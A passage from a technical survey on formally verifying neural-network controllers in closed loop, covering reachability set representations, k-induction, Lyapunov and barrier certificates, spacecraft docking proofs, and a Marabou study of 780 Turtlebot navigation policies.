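| Box | $[-0.4,\,0.6]$ | $[-1.4,\,1.6]$ | −1.4 to 1.6 |
| Zonotope | $-0.5\alpha+0.05+0.05\beta$ | $0.5\alpha+0.05+0.05\beta$ | −0.5 to 0.6 |
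| Polynomial zonotope | $-0.5\alpha+0.1\alpha^2$ | $0.5\alpha+0.1\alpha^2$ | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| Taylor model | $-0.5x_0+0.1x_0^2+[0,0]$ | $0.5x_0+0.1x_0^2+[0,0]$ | −0.4 to 0.6 |

A box stores one interval per variable and no link between variables. A zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

$$c+\alpha_1 g_1+\dots+\alpha_p g_p,\qquad \alpha_j\in[-1,1].$$

In the table, the state is $x=\alpha$. The same $\alpha$ appears in the action, so the state and action can partly cancel. But a zonotope can't store $\alpha^2$. Since $0.1\alpha^2$ lies between 0 and 0.1, the tool replaces it with $0.05+0.05\beta$, where $\beta$ is a new symbol with no link to the state.

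Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the symbols, so they can represent curved sets. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues use them in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) to follow a set through the network neuron by neuron, replacing each activation function with a quadratic curve. On the range $[-1,1]$, for example, $0.25(z+1)^2$ can replace ReLU. ReLU is never above this curve and at most 0.25 below it, whereas the usual zonotope method needs a straight band 0.5 high.

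A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. When its variables are the initial state and time, the polynomial approximates the map from each initial state to the state reached later. POLAR-Express uses Taylor models this way, including inside the network. Wang and colleagues argue that such a map works better than a bare set for large initial sets and long horizons, though it often takes more computation.

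A tool that keeps a link within one step still loses accuracy if it converts the result to a box after every step. If a square turns by 45 degrees per step, the smallest upright box around it after one step is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but a tool that draws a new box each time has one 16 times too wide, an error known as the wrapping effect. A tool avoids it by multiplying the eight rotations together and computing a box only at the end. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give wrapping as the likely reason their tool CLIPPER, which reports boxes, is slower than CORA on the navigation benchmark, where the set turns with the robot's heading.

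Taylor models also have this problem, because their remainders are boxes. POLAR-Express therefore keeps the linear operations on each remainder in symbolic form as the remainder passes through the network. Polynomial zonotopes represent the leftover errors as vectors that can point in any direction, which Kochdumper and colleagues say prevents the rapid remainder growth seen in Taylor models.

A more accurate approximation of one neuron can give a less accurate result for the network. Wang and colleagues compare two polynomials for the same smooth activation function, with errors of up to 0.00019 and 0.00024. When the input is uncertain by ±0.1, the polynomial with the smaller error produces a remainder of about ±0.047, compared with ±0.025 for the other. POLAR-Express computes the result with both polynomials and keeps the better one.

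For ReLU networks and linear discrete-time plants, a tool can avoid approximation. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow any linear constraints on the symbols. When a neuron can be active or inactive, the tool splits the star in two and adds the matching constraint to each half. State and action share the same symbols throughout, so each half contains exactly the states that lead to its actions. The number of stars grows quickly with time. To reduce computation, another version merges them into a single convex set after each step. Tran and colleagues applied the method to an emergency braking controller trained with DDPG. They found the region of initial conditions from which the car is guaranteed to be safe by varying the conditions step by step until the method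 could no longer prove safety. An older method based on polyhedra, which drops the link between state and action, could not prove safety because its errors grew rapidly. The proof applies to a linear model of the car that they had fitted to data from a driving simulator.

### Splitting the initial set

A tool that fails on the whole initial set can split it and run the loop on each piece. In Everett's experiment, splitting the set into 16 pieces reduced the linear method's error from 1,590 to 34 and raised its running time to 0.26 seconds. A more elaborate method without splitting took 43 seconds and had an error of 207.

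The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables that start in a range, as it does with the number of network inputs. The navigation robot has four state variables, but its initial heading and speed are fixed, so halving each remaining range once gives only four pieces. With six uncertain variables, halving each range gives 64 pieces, and cutting each into ten parts gives a million.

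Controllers that choose from a list of actions, such as those trained with DDQN, depend even more on splitting. Their action jumps between values, so a linear function of the state describes it poorly near a jump. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divide the state space into cells and use a network verifier to find every action the controller can choose in each cell. They then follow each possible action to all the cells it can reach. They tested this on mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to climb out. If a cell could lead back to itself, they divided it further, since otherwise the computed set would never leave it. They ended up with 341,523 cells and proved that the car reaches the goal from every starting state.

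The verifier ReluVal found 344,127 combinations of cell and action in 73 seconds, so more than 99% of cells allowed only one action. Testing 100 random points per cell missed one combination, and a single omission makes the proof unsound. Mountain car has only two state variables, and four variables at the same average resolution would require about 117 billion cells.

A tool can also split the set later in the run. CLIPPER, which works in discrete time, links copies of the network and plant for all time steps into one large computation. It can then express a later state as a linear function of the initial state and cut the set at whichever step should give the largest improvement. Each piece gets its own bounds for the remaining steps. On two benchmarks, with 96 pieces in each case, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start, but took 15 to 25% longer.

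### Proving a violation

Splitting cannot prove a false specification, so tools also look for a run that violates it. CORA and JuliaReach confirm such a run with guaranteed error bounds through validated simulation, which uses the same set-based methods as a proof but starts from a single point.

Starting from a single point removes most of the difficulty. In the example with $u=-0.5x$, the start $x_0=1$ gives exactly $u=-0.5$ and $x_1=0.5$, even if the tool passes only ranges between the network and the plant. If each step multiplied an initial rounding error of $10^{-16}$ by 1.5, the error would still be only about $2\times10^{-11}$ after 30 steps.

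The harder part is finding a suitable starting state, since random sampling can easily miss a small region of bad ones.

### How four tools build the loop

The four tools in the 2026 competition differ mainly in how they pass information between network and plant.

CORA represents both the states and the actions as polynomial zonotopes. The network's output set of actions contains the same symbols as its input set of states. CORA matches these symbols when it joins the two sets for the next control period, which preserves the dependence between states and actions. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA can also automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons.

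JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between them in every period. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, describe how it limits the error this introduces. The conversion to a zonotope keeps the linear part of each polynomial and encloses the rest in an interval. For example, $0.6\alpha_1^2-0.5\alpha_1+0.4\alpha_2+1.7$ becomes $2.0-0.5\alpha_1+0.4\alpha_2\pm0.3$, because the squared term lies between 0 and 0.6. After the network step, JuliaReach returns to its original Taylor model of the state and replaces only the part that describes the actions. This preserves nonlinear relations among the state variables. JuliaReach still retains less of the dependence between state and action than CORA does, and Kochdumper and colleagues call this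 loss of dependencies JuliaReach's bottleneck.

CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network by backward propagation and combines them symbolically with Taylor models of the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains one way to combine the two. Upper and lower bounds with the same slope, as in $-0.5x\pm0.05$, already form a linear Taylor model. Backward propagation often gives much tighter bounds than passing a linear Taylor model forward through the network, because forward propagation approximates each layer without regard to the layers after it. CROWN-Reach splits the state space when its bounds are too loose. It can compute the network bounds on a GPU, while the Taylor models run on CPUs.

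immrax, which Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, built for fast parallel computation, turns the problem into a single simulation. It follows the lower and upper limits of every state variable, so the robot's four variables become eight. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) combines this idea with linear bounds on the network. To find how fast an upper limit moves, the method considers only states that lie on that limit. Suppose the example's controller acts continuously, so that $\dot x=-0.5x$. At the upper limit $h$, the state is $h$ and the rate is $-0.5h$, so the limit shrinks to 0.7% of its initial value in ten seconds. If the method used the action's range over the whole box, the rate would be $+0.5h$ and the limit would grow 148-fold.

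Because immrax lets the action vary continuously, its proofs do not cover a controller that holds each action until the next reading. A newer method in the tool replaces boxes with polytopes, which suit sets that turn or stretch.

Published comparisons do not settle which design is best. Kochdumper and colleagues found the method in their own tool, CORA, significantly faster than its competitors on all but two of their benchmarks, comparing it against times that the other tools' developers had published. A year later, Wang and colleagues reported the best speed and tightness for their own tool, POLAR-Express, in a comparison that included CORA.

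Akinwande and colleagues found that CORA computed the smallest final set on six of twelve discrete-time problems but failed on an airplane with twelve state variables and a rotating body with six. They suggest that the computation it needs grows too fast with the number of variables. That can't be the whole explanation, since CORA verified the rotating body and a twelve-variable drone in the 2026 competition, which used continuous time. Their comparison also replaced the plant's motion with one straight-line step per time step. A proof for that model doesn't cover the moments between steps and doesn't carry over to the original plant.

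### What is undecidable

A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. Whether a question about closed loops is decidable depends on the plant, the network and the time limit.

Without a time limit, it is undecidable whether a closed loop with a general nonlinear plant ever reaches a given state from a given start. Wang and colleagues note that this holds even for plants that move in discrete steps. So no tool can be both sound and complete for all such systems.

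Schilling and colleagues state that, for plants described by nonlinear differential equations, it is still undecidable in general whether a given state belongs to the exact reachable set at a fixed time $t$. Some narrower classes are decidable. The star method of Tran and colleagues computes the exact answer for a linear discrete-time plant, a ReLU network, a fixed number of steps and sets described by linear inequalities. If the plant's equations are instead polynomials with rational coefficients, the question becomes a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities, which Tarski's decision procedure for real numbers can settle in principle. Both cases contain the single-decision check, so they are NP-hard.

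Smooth activation functions raise a separate difficulty, even for a network without a plant. *Verisig* (2018) shows that reachability for such a network is decidable with one hidden layer, but its proof for deeper networks depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials.

These results do not rule out a proof for a particular controller. Suppose the horizon is fixed, the controller is continuous and the plant's equations are well behaved. If every trajectory stays some distance away from the obstacle, a fine enough enclosure will prove it. If some trajectory goes clearly inside, a thorough enough search with validated simulation will find one. Only when a trajectory touches the obstacle's edge but none goes inside can both methods fail however long they run. In practice, tools run out of time or memory long before that limit matters.

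## Proofs without a time limit

A proof that the navigation robot avoids its obstacle for six seconds doesn't cover the seventh. Following the trajectories for longer takes more computation and still stops at a finite time. A proof for all time relies instead on the fact that the closed loop has no memory. If $g$ combines one decision of the controller with one step of the plant, then

$$x_{k+1} = g(x_k),$$

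and the next state depends only on the current one. A property of $g$ that holds throughout a region therefore applies again at every later step, as long as the state stays in that region.

### A reachable set that stops growing

The loop from the previous section needs only one extra comparison. After each step, the tool checks whether the new set $\hat R_k$ lies inside the union of the sets it has already computed. If it does, the computation has reached a fixed point, and further steps add nothing. Every state in the union leads to another state in the union, so no trajectory from the initial set ever leaves it. Control engineers call such a set forward invariant. If neither the union nor the flowpipes between readings touch the unsafe set, the controller is safe forever.

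In the earlier example $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$, suppose the tool has shown that the action lies within $-0.5x\pm0.05$. Starting from $[-1,1]$, the next set is $[-0.55,0.55]$. Because this set lies inside the first, a single step proves that the state never leaves $[-1,1]$. For the same controller, a tool that passes only ranges between the network and the plant computes $[-1.55,1.55]$, and its sets keep growing, so it never finds a fixed point.

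There may also be no fixed point because the plant never settles. A robot that passes its obstacle and keeps driving across an endless floor is safe, but it keeps reaching new positions. A fixed point proves only safety, since the state could circle inside the set forever without reaching the goal.

### k-induction

The set of safe states is often not forward invariant, even when the controller is safe. Suppose the controller overshoots, with $u=-1.5x$, so that $x_{k+1}=-0.5x_k$, and the specification is $-0.4\le x\le 1$. The state $x=1$ is safe but leads to $-0.5$, which is unsafe. If the initial set is $[0,0.6]$, however, no trajectory reaches $x=1$.

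k-induction can rule out such states by assuming $k$ safe states in a row instead of one. It has two parts:

- From the initial set, the first $k$ states are safe.
- Whenever any $k$ consecutive states are safe, the next one is safe too.

With $k=2$, the first part holds because $x_0$ lies in $[0,0.6]$ and $x_1$ in $[-0.3,0]$. For the second part, suppose $x$ and $-0.5x$ are both safe. Then $x$ lies in $[-0.4,0.8]$, so the third state, $0.25x$, lies in $[-0.1,0.2]$ and is safe. Together, the two parts prove safety for all time. But the solver has to handle $k$ copies of the network at once, so the method is practical only for small $k$.

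A k-induction proof that a controller reaches a goal needs a quantity that cannot fall forever, such as the distance to the goal. If this distance falls by at least some fixed $\epsilon>0$ within $k$ steps from every state outside the goal, the controller must eventually reach the goal.

### A spacecraft that moves towards its target

Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, applied k-induction to a docking task. A 12-kilogram spacecraft moves in two dimensions and must come within half a metre of another spacecraft. Its state is two coordinates and two velocities, and its thrusters push with up to one newton along each axis. At distance $d$ from the other spacecraft, its speed may not exceed $0.2+0.002054\,d$ metres per second. The 2026 competition's docking benchmark has the same kind of limit.

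Mandal and colleagues started from a published PPO design with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Marabou took a long time on this network and, in many regions, found counterexamples for every $k$ they tried. In one counterexample, the craft moved steadily away from its target and turned round only after many steps. They then reduced each hidden layer to 20 neurons, replaced tanh with ReLU, and removed the speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs. During training, they also rewarded the controller for reducing the Manhattan distance $|x|+|y|$, which is easier for a solver to handle than the straight-line distance.

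Even the new controller sometimes moves away from its target, so the proof could not rely on distance alone. They instead checked that, after $k$ steps, either the Manhattan distance or the sum of the two speeds $|\dot x|+|\dot y|$ has fallen by more than $\epsilon$. They covered positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. Marabou proved the property in all 71 subregions, with $k$ between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. Half the subregions took less than two seconds, but the slowest took 72 minutes. Subregions near the target were the hardest to verify.

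The result proves that the craft must move closer to its target at some point, but not that it docks, because it could drift away again afterwards. If the craft never moved closer, its speed would have to fall by $\epsilon$ again and again until it was negative, which is impossible. Mandal and colleagues left for future work the missing step, a proof that a craft moving towards its target keeps getting closer. The property also doesn't cover the speed limit, or a craft that leaves the checked range. Still, the controller came directly from reinforcement learning, with no retraining against a certificate.

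Several reachability methods failed on the same system:

- Following sets forward from the start never produced a set that fitted inside the docking region. Working backwards from the docking region, it was hard to find large enough sets of earlier states.
- Dividing the state space into cells, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for mountain car, produced cycles however finely they divided it. Every cell also had a path out of the region. Such paths can combine moves that no single trajectory makes.

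Before settling on the Manhattan distance, Mandal and colleagues also tried to state the k-induction property in polar coordinates. Polar coordinates made the straight-line distance a single variable but made the equations of motion too nonlinear to verify.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state. Its conditions concern only one step of the closed loop, but they imply a property of every trajectory.

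A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that the state converges to a target $x^*$. On a forward invariant set around the target, it must satisfy

$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \text{ for } x\neq x^*,\qquad V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)V(x)$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Applying the last condition $k$ times gives $V(x_k)\le(1-\kappa)^kV(x_0)$, which shrinks to zero. If $V$ is continuous and the set is closed and bounded, the state must approach the only point where $V$ is zero.

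A barrier function $B$ proves safety. Its conditions are

$$B(x)\le 0 \text{ on } X_0,\qquad B(x)>0 \text{ on } U,\qquad B(x)\le 0\ \Rightarrow\ B(g(x))\le 0 .$$

Every trajectory starts with $B\le0$, and no step can make $B$ positive, so no trajectory enters $U$. The states with $B\le 0$ form a forward invariant set, like the set found at a fixed point. Here, though, somebody proposes the set and the tool only has to check it.

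Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine both ideas for tasks with a goal region $G$. They choose numbers $\alpha>\beta$ and $\epsilon>0$ and require

$$V\le\beta \text{ on } X_0,\qquad V\ge\alpha \text{ on } U,\qquad V(x)-V(g(x))\ge\epsilon \text{ if } x\notin G \text{ and } V(x)\le\beta .$$

Until the state reaches the goal $G$, $V$ falls at every step and so never rises to $\alpha$. If $m$ is the lowest value of $V$, then $V$ can fall at most $(\beta-m)/\epsilon$ times, so the state reaches $G$ within about that many steps. The guarantee ends when the state reaches $G$, which is enough for docking.

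The one-dimensional controller with $u$ within $-0.5x\pm0.05$ shows how this works. Let $X_0=[-1,1]$, and let the unsafe states be $|x|\ge2$ and the goal $|x|\le0.2$. Take $V(x)=|x|$, $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=2$. Since $|g(x)|\le0.5|x|+0.05$, each step lowers $V$ by at least $0.5|x|-0.05$, which is more than 0.05 outside the goal. All three conditions therefore hold with $\epsilon=0.05$, and the state reaches the goal within 20 steps. The function $B(x)=|x|-1$ is a barrier for the same problem, because a state with $|x|\le1$ leads to one with $|x|\le0.55$.

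If the action is exactly $-0.5x$, then $V(x)=|x|$ is also a Lyapunov function with $\kappa=0.5$. With the gap of ±0.05, the proof fails near zero because the bounds allow the state to move from 0 to 0.05. Tools therefore usually leave out a small region around the target and prove only that the state reaches that region.

A controller may be stable even if a candidate Lyapunov function fails its conditions. For $x_{k+1}=-0.5x_k$, let $V(x)=x$ for positive states and $V(x)=-3x$ for negative ones. The step from 1 to −0.5 raises $V$ from 1 to 1.5, although the state is converging to zero. The function $|x|$ halves at every step, which proves convergence.

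### Learning a certificate

For most plants nobody knows a suitable function in advance, so researchers train a second network to be the certificate. They train it on a sample of states, penalising the network for each state that violates a condition. A penalty of zero on the sample doesn't prove anything about the states in between, so a verifier searches the whole region for a counterexample. If it finds one, the researchers add that state, and often some states near it, to the sample and train again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

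In the failed candidate above, for example, let the slope on the negative side be an adjustable number $s$, so that $V(x)=-sx$ for $x<0$, and start with $s=3$. The verifier returns $x=1$, where the next value of $V$ is $0.5s=1.5$. Retraining on this state lowers $s$ until $0.5s$ is below 1. Any $s$ between 0.5 and 2 satisfies the conditions, so the next check can succeed.

Each check involves only one step of the closed loop, so a verifier for single decisions can carry it out. However, α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes of states, and the region $V(x)<\rho$ that the proof needs usually has another shape. Requiring $V$ to fall everywhere in a surrounding box is often too strict. In their tutorial on the tool, Li and colleagues instead check that every state in the box either has $V(x)\ge\rho$ or leads to a state in the box with a sufficiently lower $V$. This proves that trajectories starting in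 the region stay there and converge.

The loop can adjust the controller along with the certificate. This makes success more likely, but the controller that passes is then different from the original.

### Certificates for the docking spacecraft

The certificate study by Mandal and colleagues did this for the docking task. PPO alone had produced controllers that almost always docked but did not reliably obey the speed limit. In 4,000 simulated runs each, a network with two layers of 32 neurons kept to the limit in only 5%, and one with two layers of 64 did so in all of them. For the proofs, Mandal and colleagues took a PPO controller with two layers of 20 neurons and retrained it jointly with a certificate network with two layers of 30, using Marabou to find counterexamples.

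Each attempt could run for up to 12 hours. With the plain conditions, one of five attempts succeeded for starting positions up to 1 metre from the target along each axis, and none succeeded for larger distances. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the certificate's value in the goal and unsafe regions, so the network had to learn only the rest. With this change, all five attempts succeeded at 1 and 2 metres and two of five at 3 metres, but none at 4 or 5.

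They composed certificates to cover more distant starting positions. If one controller provably docks from every state with $V_0\le\beta_0$, a second controller only has to bring the craft from farther away into that region, where the first takes over. A sequence of five controllers and certificates covered starting positions up to 11 metres along each axis, in a little over nine hours. In every composed configuration they tried, all five attempts at the final stage succeeded.

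This proves both docking and the speed limit for a craft that starts at rest, which k-induction had not done. It covers the state at each control step but not the motion in between. It also gives almost no information about how long docking takes. Mandal and colleagues used $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=10^{-7}$, so if the lowest value of the certificate were 0, the proof would allow up to ten million steps. Simulated runs of most of their PPO controllers took between 50 and 60 steps.

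### Two-stage training

Later work has extended certificates to larger regions and more state variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together from scratch, without a reward. The plant moves in continuous time, so $V$ must decrease along trajectories, with $\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0$, where $f$ is the closed-loop dynamics.

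The method addresses the choice of training states. The states from which the controller reaches its target form the region of attraction, and for a cart that balances a pole this region filled less than 1% of the training box. Random samples would therefore almost all lie outside it. A theorem by Zubov describes a function that is below 1 inside the region and approaches 1 at its edge. One such function is

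$$W(x)=\tanh\Big(a\int_0^\infty \|\phi(t,x)\|^p\,dt\Big),$$

where $\phi(t,x)$ is the state at time $t$ after starting from $x$, the target is at zero, and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. The integral is finite if the state settles quickly enough, and $W$ is set to 1 if the integral is infinite.

The first stage trains $V$ towards such a function. It takes some samples from inside the current estimate of the region and some from where $V$ is close to 1, and enlarges the training box when converging trajectories leave it. The second stage searches for counterexamples with gradient attacks and retrains on them.

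Li and colleagues ran the procedure with five seeds per system. All runs succeeded, but the standard of success was lower for plants with more state variables.

| Plants | State variables | Evidence | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, double integrator, pendulum, path tracking | 2 | Formal proof | 5 of 5 in each of six settings |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Formal proof | 5 of 5 |
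| Planar aircraft, planar quadrotor, ducted fan | 6 | Attacks found no violation | 5 of 5 for each |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | Sampled trajectories converged | 5 of 5 |

For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN took about 58 hours to prove a weaker property, that trajectories never leave a certain region around the target. The proof for the cart and pole took 21 hours, compared with about four seconds for plants with two variables. For the 12-variable quadrotor, more than a million sampled trajectories converged, but longer attacks often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

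In an experiment with the cart and pole, all runs passed the trajectory test after the first stage alone, but none passed the attack test or the formal check. The controllers may well have been stable, since a violation shows only that the certificate is wrong. With both stages, all runs passed all three tests.

The success rate also depends on how large a region the proof has to cover. DITL, an earlier method, succeeded in all five runs on the cart and pole as well, but its regions had an average volume of 0.021, compared with 306 for the two-stage method.

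### Exact checks for ReLU certificates

In *Hyperlyve* (November 2026), Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues presented a faster way to check certificates that are ReLU networks. Their tool treats each of the network's linear regions separately. Because $V$ is linear within a region, its lowest value there is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that $V$ is positive. The gradient of $V$ is also constant within a region, so the tool only has to bound the closed loop's motion $f$.

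The function $V(x)=|x|$ is a ReLU network with two neurons, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its gradient is 1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$, so for $V$ to decrease along $\dot x=f(x)$, $f(x)$ must be negative when $x$ is positive and positive when $x$ is negative. The system $\dot x=-0.5x$ satisfies both conditions except at zero. Hyperlyve excludes from verification a box that extends only $10^{-6}$ from the target along each axis, while the other tools in the comparison exclude $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$.

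The tool finds the regions by starting in one and crossing each of its faces into the next, using many processors in parallel. Yarbrough and colleagues also ran this step on two networks from reinforcement learning benchmarks. A lunar lander controller with eight inputs and two layers of 64 neurons had only 734 regions in the tested range, compared with the earlier worst-case estimate $n^{hd}$ of about $8\times10^{28}$. A larger network with two layers of 256 neurons had 6.4 million regions, which Hyperlyve listed in under 16 minutes.

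Hyperlyve's largest gain on a controlled plant was for a two-jointed robot arm with four state variables. It checked a valid certificate for the arm in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, Vibecheck, both reached the one-hour limit. Learning and proving the certificate together took 53 minutes. On easier plants the differences were small, and Vibecheck was faster on one.

Yarbrough and colleagues present the result as a proof of stability throughout the chosen box. Their three tests check the value of $V$ at the target, its sign and its decrease, but not whether trajectories stay in the box. One of their test systems has $\dot x_1=-x_1+x_1x_2$ on a box from −10 to 10 in both variables. At the corner (10, 10), $x_1$ grows at a rate of 90, so the trajectory immediately leaves the region where the tool has checked $V$. This system is known to converge from every starting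 point, but the tests alone prove convergence only from a region $V\le c$ that lies inside the box. The tutorial by Li and colleagues adds a condition on the box's boundary for this reason.

Hyperlyve trains only the certificate and leaves the controller unchanged, so it could in principle be used on a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Its stability tests included two neural controllers, one for a robot arm and one for balancing a pendulum. The robot arm's controller came from a method that learns a different kind of stability certificate, called a contraction metric. Yarbrough and colleagues do not say how the pendulum controller was trained. They used the two networks trained by reinforcement learning only to count regions and proved nothing about those networks' closed loops.

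## How many navigation policies pass, by learning algorithm

Most of the certificates in the previous section are for controllers that researchers trained or retrained with verification in mind. Amir and colleagues tested controllers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without that aim. They trained 780 controllers for the wheeled robot described earlier and checked each one against six properties, and two passed all six.

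### The robot and its controllers

The robot is a Turtlebot 3, a research platform roughly the size of a shoebox. Its seven laser beams point 30 degrees apart across the half circle in front of it, and each measures distances up to one metre. "Forward" moves the robot 5 centimetres, and "left" and "right" turn it by 30 degrees on the spot.

Every network has nine inputs, two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons and three outputs, one per action. Earlier work on the same kind of robot used 64 neurons per layer. Amir and colleagues chose 16 because the smaller networks succeeded about as often and took less time to verify.

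The networks were trained in simulation with DDQN, REINFORCE and PPO, using the same reward for all three. Each algorithm produced 260 controllers, from 52 random seeds with five networks saved per seed at different points in training. Only controllers that had reached a success rate of at least 96% during training were kept, so simulation gave little reason to prefer one over another. For the proofs, the REINFORCE and PPO networks always took the highest-scoring action instead of sampling one at random.

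### Six properties

Three of the properties concern collisions and cover a single decision. For the forward collision, the range of inputs is

$$x_{\text{ahead}}\in[0.135,\,0.185],\qquad x_{\text{other beams}}\in[0.2,\,1],\qquad d_{\text{target}}\in[0.2,\,1],$$

in metres for the beams, with the target in any direction. The sensor sits at the robot's centre, so an obstacle at 0.135 already touches the body, and one step forward from 0.185 brings the robot into contact. The other beams leave room to turn away. A controller violates the property if it chooses "forward" anywhere in this range. The left and right collision properties place the near obstacle on the beam 30 degrees to that side of centre, where the robot is wide enough to hit it.

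The other three properties concern loops. Amir and colleagues wanted to check that the robot eventually reaches its target, but could not express this without a map of the surroundings. Instead, they searched for situations where the robot turns on the spot forever. In an alternating loop, it turns right and then left, which returns it to its original heading and readings, so a deterministic controller keeps repeating the two turns. In a left cycle or a right cycle, the robot makes 12 turns in the same direction, completing a full circle.

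A query about a loop contains one copy of the network for each decision, and the inputs of each copy have to follow from the previous turn. This is easy because the beams are 30 degrees apart, the same angle as each turn. If the beam straight ahead reads 0.4 and the robot turns right, the same obstacle is now 30 degrees to its left, so the neighbouring beam reads 0.4. Six of the seven readings move over by one place, and one is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to it changes by 30 degrees. As long as nothing else in the room moves, this describes the plant exactly, so the loop checks are true closed-loop checks for a robot that turns in place.

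The cycle checks also detect controllers that avoid collisions by never driving. A controller that always turned left would pass all three collision checks but fail the left-cycle check.

### What counts as a violation

The three algorithms produce scores on very different scales. To compare them, Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the wrong action outscored the others by a certain margin. For each algorithm, they measured the gap between the two highest-scoring actions in about 4,000 ordinary decisions and set the margin at the 75th percentile of these gaps. The margin was 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for REINFORCE and 4.821 for PPO. For the loops, they divided the margin by the number of decisions in the query.

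"Passing" is therefore weaker here than "verified" in the earlier sections. A controller whose output only slightly favors driving into an obstacle still passes. Removing the margin could not reduce the number of failures, and might increase it more for one algorithm than for another.

### The counts

Marabou had up to 12 hours for each of the 4,680 queries. It usually decided a collision query in seconds and an alternating loop in minutes, but 12-step cycles usually took hours, and many timed out. The table shows how many of the 260 controllers per algorithm violated each property, with undecided cases in brackets.

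| Property | Decisions | DDQN | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left collision | 1 | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Forward collision | 1 | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Right collision | 1 | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating loop | 2 | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Left cycle | 12 | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Right cycle | 12 | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

Of the 780 controllers, 752 violated at least one collision property: all 260 trained with DDQN, 256 with REINFORCE and 236 with PPO. Counting the loop properties as well, 778 violated at least one property. The two that violated none were both trained with PPO.

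Amir and colleagues searched for the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which each of those two policies would still drive forward. The distance was about 0.42 metres for one and 0.88 metres for the other, which is almost the full range of the beams. A policy that cautious can keep a robot from reaching a target near an obstacle.

PPO has the fewest violations of every collision property, but REINFORCE does better on the alternating loop. 55.8% of REINFORCE controllers can enter that loop, compared with 82.3% for PPO and 100% for DDQN. Very few REINFORCE controllers are known to get stuck turning left, but 120 can get stuck turning right. Nothing in the task favours one direction so strongly, and Amir and colleagues found no such bias with PPO or DDQN.

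The reported violation rates for cycles are 44.8% for DDQN, 30.7% for REINFORCE and 12.4% for PPO. These rates exclude undecided queries, which make up 52% of the cycle queries for DDQN, 22% for REINFORCE and 13% for PPO. Depending on how the undecided queries would resolve, the true rate is between 22% and 73% for DDQN, 24% and 46% for REINFORCE, and 11% and 24% for PPO. PPO probably has the lowest rate, but either of the other two could have the highest. Because all the networks are the same size, the timeouts also suggest that DDQN's networks were harder for Marabou to verify.

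Amir and colleagues checked whether controllers unlearned good properties during training. They called the five snapshots from a seed unstable if a later one violated a cycle property that an earlier one had satisfied. Across the two cycle properties, they found 21 unstable cases for DDQN, 10 for REINFORCE and one for PPO. They connect PPO's low count with its design, which limits how much each update can change the controller.

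### Tests on the real robot

Amir and colleagues then ran controllers on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that ones that had failed verification did collide or get stuck in loops. The counterexamples can therefore occur on a real robot, not only in the solver's equations, but the test doesn't show how often the robot would get into such positions by itself.

They also searched for collisions with a gradient attack from the centre of the input range, which needs less computation. It found 1,421 of the 2,126 violations that Marabou had found, including 88% of those for REINFORCE, 58% for PPO and 53% for DDQN. Judged by the attack alone, DDQN would look much safer than REINFORCE, with 405 violations against 671, but Marabou found almost the same number for both (765 for DDQN and 761 for REINFORCE). A comparison of learning algorithms that relies on attacks can therefore measure how easy the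 networks are to attack instead of how safe they are.

### Is PPO safer?

About a quarter of the PPO controllers pass the left collision check, compared with one DDQN controller and five REINFORCE controllers. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even if each algorithm's 260 controllers are counted as only 52 independent runs because each seed supplied five.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Amir and colleagues used one task and one group of settings per algorithm. DDQN, for example, learned from a memory of only 5,000 past experiences, and a larger memory might have produced different controllers. PPO was generally the fastest to reach a high success rate, so its saved networks may have had more training after learning the task. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations from a general advantage of PPO. Amir and colleagues say PPO produced the safest controllers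 in their setting, but add that this means greater robustness to corner cases, not necessarily better performance at the task.

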